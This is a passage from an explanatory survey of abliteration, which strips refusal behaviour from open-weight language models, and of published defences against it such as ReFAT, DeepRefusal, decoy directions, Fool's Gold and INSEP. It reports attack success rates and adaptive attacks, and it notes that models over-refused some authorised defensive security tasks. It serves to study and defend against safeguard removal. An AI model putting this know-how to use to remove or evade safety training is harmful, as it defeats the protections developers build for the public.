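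The result complicates the idea that abliteration frees a model from censorship. Some of the bias is in the answers, and an edit aimed at refusals has no particular reason to remove it. But the models may have learned this bias from web text in the first stage of training, before safety training. In 740,000 web documents, passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. If the bias came from text like that, its survival is little evidence that values from safety training are durable. "Shallow" fairly describes how these models learned to refuse, but the case for applying the word to everything else developers train into them is much weaker.

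### Consequences for releasing weights

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* expresses the hope that its result will inform decisions about publishing the weights of more powerful models. The result is most directly useful for testing. Carleo and colleagues point out that a model that refuses a task looks the same as one that can't do it until someone removes the refusal. A developer that tested only the original 14B model would have missed its ability entirely. Users can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model, so developers need to know what it can do without them.

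Even that test could understate the risk, because someone who can edit a model can also train it for a particular task. In Isaac and Gervais' experiments, training raised the security score far more than suppressing refusals did, so a worst-case test would have to include both.

Defenders of open models can cite the same evidence. Removing refusals from the 3B model in *Willing but Unable* made it no better at writing flawed code. If danger depends on ability, a model that can't give meaningful help with a weapon doesn't become a weapons risk when its refusals are removed. In 2024, Nanda thought models couldn't yet give that help with biological weapons. The argument is sound for weak models, but it must be rechecked with each stronger release.

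Refusals also interfere with legitimate work. The 14B model refused every request for examples that could train flaw detectors, and Isaac and Gervais' models refused about one in six authorised defensive tasks. A company that hosts a model can check who a customer is and make an exception. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that for someone running it privately, so the user has to remove the refusals. Privacy is a reason to use such a model, especially for anyone working with confidential code.

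A reader of the forum discussion added that open release is a problem only under further assumptions, such as that attackers gain more from the model than defenders do. Defenders clearly gain something in software security, as the work on flaw detectors shows. A comparable gain is harder to see for biological weapons, so a single rule for all open-weight models is hard to justify on these grounds. The existing evidence of misuse is anecdotal, so it doesn't settle the matter.

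Researchers who make abliterated models don't agree on whether to publish them. Carleo and colleagues withheld their edited models and the scripts that produced them, and Isaac and Gervais withheld their fine-tuned versions. Young released most of the edited models but kept back five versions of one Gemma model. Withholding a modified model does little if others can make their own from the public original. The original model's developer has more influence than these researchers, but only before releasing it.

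## Can open-weight models be made to keep refusing?

A developer who wants refusals to survive abliteration has one chance to build in a defence, before publishing the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can then study that defence, try one edit after another and keep the version that refuses least.

The protection also has to be in a model's first release. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, points out that an attacker who has the original, unprotected model can edit that one instead. A defence invented today therefore can't protect Llama 3, or any other model whose unprotected weights are already public.

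### Training a sturdier refusal

Chat models usually refuse with a short stock phrase. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity makes refusal easy to find and remove, because it concentrates the signal in one place. They fine-tuned three small models (Llama-2-7B-chat and the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5) on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a longer reply that gave a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for refusing, in that order. The training data also included 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers, which kept the models useful.

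After abliteration, the retrained models still refused 91–97% of harmful requests, a drop of at most 9 percentage points. The undefended models refused only 14–21%, a drop of 78 to 80 points. Abliteration also damaged the retrained models more. The smallest one's MMLU score fell from 59.6 to 54.4, while its undefended counterpart lost 1.3 points. This fits the idea that refusal had become entangled with other abilities, so that an attacker can't remove it without making the model less useful. The refusal rates may be somewhat too high, though, because a judge model sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so a useless reply could count as a refusal. About 11% of the edited Llama's replies were incoherent.

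In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from their activations in some training passes. They recalculated the direction every few steps because training changes it. To do well in this training, a model has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction.

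This method, ReFAT, cut the success rate of attacks that ablate the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B from 53.3% to 10.4%. Training on the same refusals without removing the direction left the rate at 50.8%, so the extra examples don't explain the drop. Some adversarial prompts still got harmful answers from the retrained model by pushing it into Italian or slang, which were rare in the requests used to compute the direction.

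*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRefusal, a method that removes the refusal direction at random layers and random points in the text during training, and also trains models to recover when a reply has already started harmfully. The researchers report that it cut attack success by about 95% across six kinds of attack, most of which don't touch the refusal direction. Against attacks that remove the direction, DeepRefusal cut success from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% on Llama-2-7B.

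DeepRefusal's results also depended on details of the training. A variant that used a separate refusal direction for each layer left Llama-3-8B answering 77.4% of harmful requests after ablation. Removing the direction more often during training made the model refuse more harmless requests that sounded risky. It refused 20% of them when the researchers never removed the direction, 28.5% at the rate they chose, and 49.5% when they always removed it.

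### Misleading the measurement

Abliteration depends on measuring the refusal direction. A defender can leave refusal where it is and corrupt the measurement instead.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) defends against abliteration by reusing neurons that contribute little to the model's output. On harmful requests, these neurons produce a strong decoy signal at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who tries to measure the refusal direction then finds mostly the decoy, and removing it leaves refusal largely intact. The method needs no fine-tuning of the base model, and one optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor.

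In one test on Llama-3-8B, decoys cut the success rate of an automated editing tool from 88.7% to 18%, but an attacker who adapted to the defence reached 65%. The best trained defence in the same comparison did only slightly better, at 58%. The 65% figure is a better guide to what a determined attacker can do, because the 18% figure describes someone who runs a standard tool once.

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) uses two adjacent layers. The first adds a misleading signal at the point where the attacker measures, and the second cancels it before it can affect the reply. Averaged across four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, the lowest refusal rate an automated search could reach rose from 16.25% to 71.75%. The search tool ran on its default settings, so Muhamed and colleagues' experience with adaptive attackers is a reason for caution about the figure.

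Truong replaces the refusal signal with small random signals, or aliases, and adjusts later layers so that they respond to an alias as they did to the original. Refusal is scored in points, not percentages. Abliteration lowered the score of an undefended Llama-3-8B from 10.03 to 5.69. With aliases, the abliterated model scored 7.85, which is 2.16 points higher and recovers about half of the loss.

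The gain on Gemma-2-9B was much larger, at 14.70 points, but it only raised the edited model's score from −16.01 to −1.31, still below the unedited model's 7.12. The defence also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.2% to 33.6%, a loss few developers would accept for a partial defence.

### False answers from an edited model

In *Fool's Gold*, Microsoft's Russinovich (2026) assumes that the attacker will remove the refusals and tries to make the edited model untrustworthy. While simulating abliteration, he trained models to give fluent answers with one critical detail wrong, such as a quantity or a temperature. Separate training objectives kept the unedited model refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones as before.

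Russinovich first used a harmless marker phrase to test whether training can tie a behaviour to the abliterated state. A model that learned the phrase under simulated abliteration used it in 0.55% of replies before real abliteration and 99.98% afterwards. Ordinary training produced the opposite pattern, with the phrase in 78.31% of replies before and 0.14% after.

The full defence met its preset criteria on seven of eight models. For those seven, a judge model rated 51–90% of the edited models' answers about chemical and biological hazards as containing a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in edited models without the defence. Someone who asks the same question many times and compares the answers can still sometimes piece together a correct procedure. This worked on 8.3% of the tested requests with Qwen3-14B and 62.5% with Qwen3.5-27B, so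 on the second model the defence mainly slows an attacker down.

Russinovich acknowledges that innocent users could also encounter the confident false answers. Someone might download an abliterated model for security research, or because it refuses less, without knowing that the original developer had trained it to mislead. Russinovich says developers would have to disclose the defence and make the origin of modified copies traceable. But the labels on such copies are unreliable, so the original developer's warning could easily get lost.

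The errors also spread beyond the subjects in the training data. On Qwen3-14B, 41% of answers to requests about other kinds of harm had fatal flaws, compared with 8% without the defence. Even before anyone edited it, gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values for ordinary laboratory procedures about 5 percentage points more often with the defence. Wrong answers can also be dangerous. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might make a procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of undefended models' wrong answers. This defence is hard to justify in a model for the general public until developers can make false answers reliably harmless.

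### Making the two kinds of request overlap

The methods that train a model to refuse without its refusal direction still leave harmful and harmless requests far apart in activation space, so an attacker can measure a new direction on the defended model. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove that gap. They measure how far each request's activation extends along the refusal direction, which gives one number per request, and calculate how separable the two groups of numbers are:

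separability = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

If the means are 4 and 0 and both variances are 1, the separability is 4² / (1 + 1) = 8, and the groups hardly overlap. If training brings the means to 1 and 0 with the same variances, the separability falls to 1² / 2 = 0.5, and many harmful requests look like harmless ones along that direction. Shrinking all the activations equally doesn't lower the measure. Halving every activation in the first example gives means of 2 and 0 and variances of 0.25, and the result is still 8.

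At each training step, the method picks out the harmful and harmless requests that are easiest to separate and trains the model to make them harder to separate. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing what it refused before, answering what it answered before, and refusing even when a reply begins with agreement.

These aims can be compatible. A model must tell harmful requests from harmless ones to refuse only the harmful ones, but it can keep that information in a form that an average doesn't reveal. In a hypothetical case, harmful requests might produce values of −3 and 3 and harmless ones −1 and 1. Both groups average 0, so the difference of means is zero, yet later layers could still separate them by absolute value.

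### The widest comparison so far

Brugere and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase compared INSEP with six published defences under five attacks, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the six were designed to resist abliteration: ReFAT, Truong's aliases, and ART, which trains a model against simulated abliteration. Of the other three, representation rerouting redirects the activations that lead to harmful output, latent adversarial training prepares a model for disturbances to its activations, and Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

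The overall score is the product of three numbers, and a perfect defence would score 1. The first number is 1 minus the average harm score across the attacks. The second is the lowest of three shares: replies that are coherent, replies that address the question, and harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. The third is the share of its original MMLU score that the model keeps.

| Defence | Mean score | Lowest score on any model |
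|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.629 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.563 | 0.326 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.370 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.087 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.039 |
| No defence | 0.469 | 0.251 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.292 |
| Refusal aliases (seven models) | 0.378 | 0.083 |

The score includes behaviour because a harm classifier also gives low scores to broken models, such as those that produce gibberish, answer a different question or refuse everything. On Qwen2.5-7B, aliases had an average harm score of 0.063, slightly better than INSEP's 0.075. But only 52.7% of the replies addressed the question, and the model kept 84.8% of its MMLU score, so its overall score was 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848, or about 0.42, compared with 0.86 for INSEP. On Llama-3.2-1B, latent adversarial training also had a lower harm score than INSEP, at 0.003, but it made the model refuse 86% of harmless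 requests.

ReFAT's result is a reason to be cautious about published success rates in general. It cut attack success by four fifths when its developers tested it on Llama-3-8B, but in this comparison it scored below no defence on five of eight models. On Qwen2.5-7B, plain abliteration produced a harm score of 0.734 with ReFAT and 0.801 without it. Part of the gap may come from the choice of models, which did not include Llama-3-8B, and the use of default settings for every published defence. But a developer choosing a defence for a new model would face the same uncertainty.

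INSEP's lead is large, and it held up, with one exception on Mistral-7B, when the researchers counted only the most damaging attack on each model. The result still calls for caution because Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP, the score and the test. Tuning the other defences raised some of their scores by as much as 0.32, and on Qwen2.5-7B representation rerouting reached 0.763, close to INSEP's worst-case score of 0.776. The comparison left out extended refusals and DeepRefusal, and decoy directions and Bait-and-Recover appeared too late to be included.

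The attackers in the test also measured the refusal direction with requests that largely overlapped INSEP's training data. The defence held when the researchers used a separate set of requests, but they did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to search for a new direction in the defended model. Wollschläger and colleagues found working refusal directions that way in undefended models, so it is an obvious next test.

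Nobody knows yet whether INSEP works on much larger models. The largest model in the comparison had 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion, 200 times as many.

### Fine-tuning and other gaps

An attacker can also remove refusals by fine-tuning, as Hartford did in 2023. INSEP's developers treated fine-tuning as a separate threat and did not test it. The tests of DeepRefusal and decoy directions also left it out. A model that passes all of these tests might therefore still stop refusing after a modest amount of further training.

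Defences against fine-tuning don't reliably protect against abliteration either. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B with two such defences, SEAM and TAR. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, while TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that refusals survive them.

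SEAM barely reduced abliteration's success rate, which was 73%, 96% and 93% on three benchmarks, compared with 85%, 97% and 97% for the undefended model. TAR helped more, cutting the rate on the first benchmark to 26%, but Kuo and colleagues give conflicting figures for the other two, either 62% or 68% for one and either 33% or 77% for the other. They counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 edited versions of the model answered it. This fairly reflects what someone with the weights can do, but overstates how many requests a typical downloaded copy would answer.

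The same researchers developed ART to try to close this gap. Added to existing defences, it reduced the success of abliteration and of a simple prompting attack by 10–20%, which still leaves a determined attacker many chances to succeed. Kuo and colleagues conclude that any safeguard that suppresses answers but leaves the harmful knowledge in the model will stay vulnerable.

Young found in November 2026 that newer open-weight models are not always harder to strip of refusal than their predecessors.

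### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, since removing refusals can't supply what a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out text related to biological threats and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Defences added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

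This is much stronger resistance than any of the refusal defences has shown, and it holds against the threat that most of them leave out. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also has to happen before the main stage of training, so, as Russinovich notes, it can't protect models that already exist.

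Filtering probably works better for some subjects than others. Making a biological weapon depends partly on specialised facts, which a developer can find in the training data and delete. Hacking relies more on general coding skill, which a developer can't filter out without ruining the model for ordinary programming. Filtering also takes knowledge away from every user, including people who defend software, and removing the model's refusals won't restore it.
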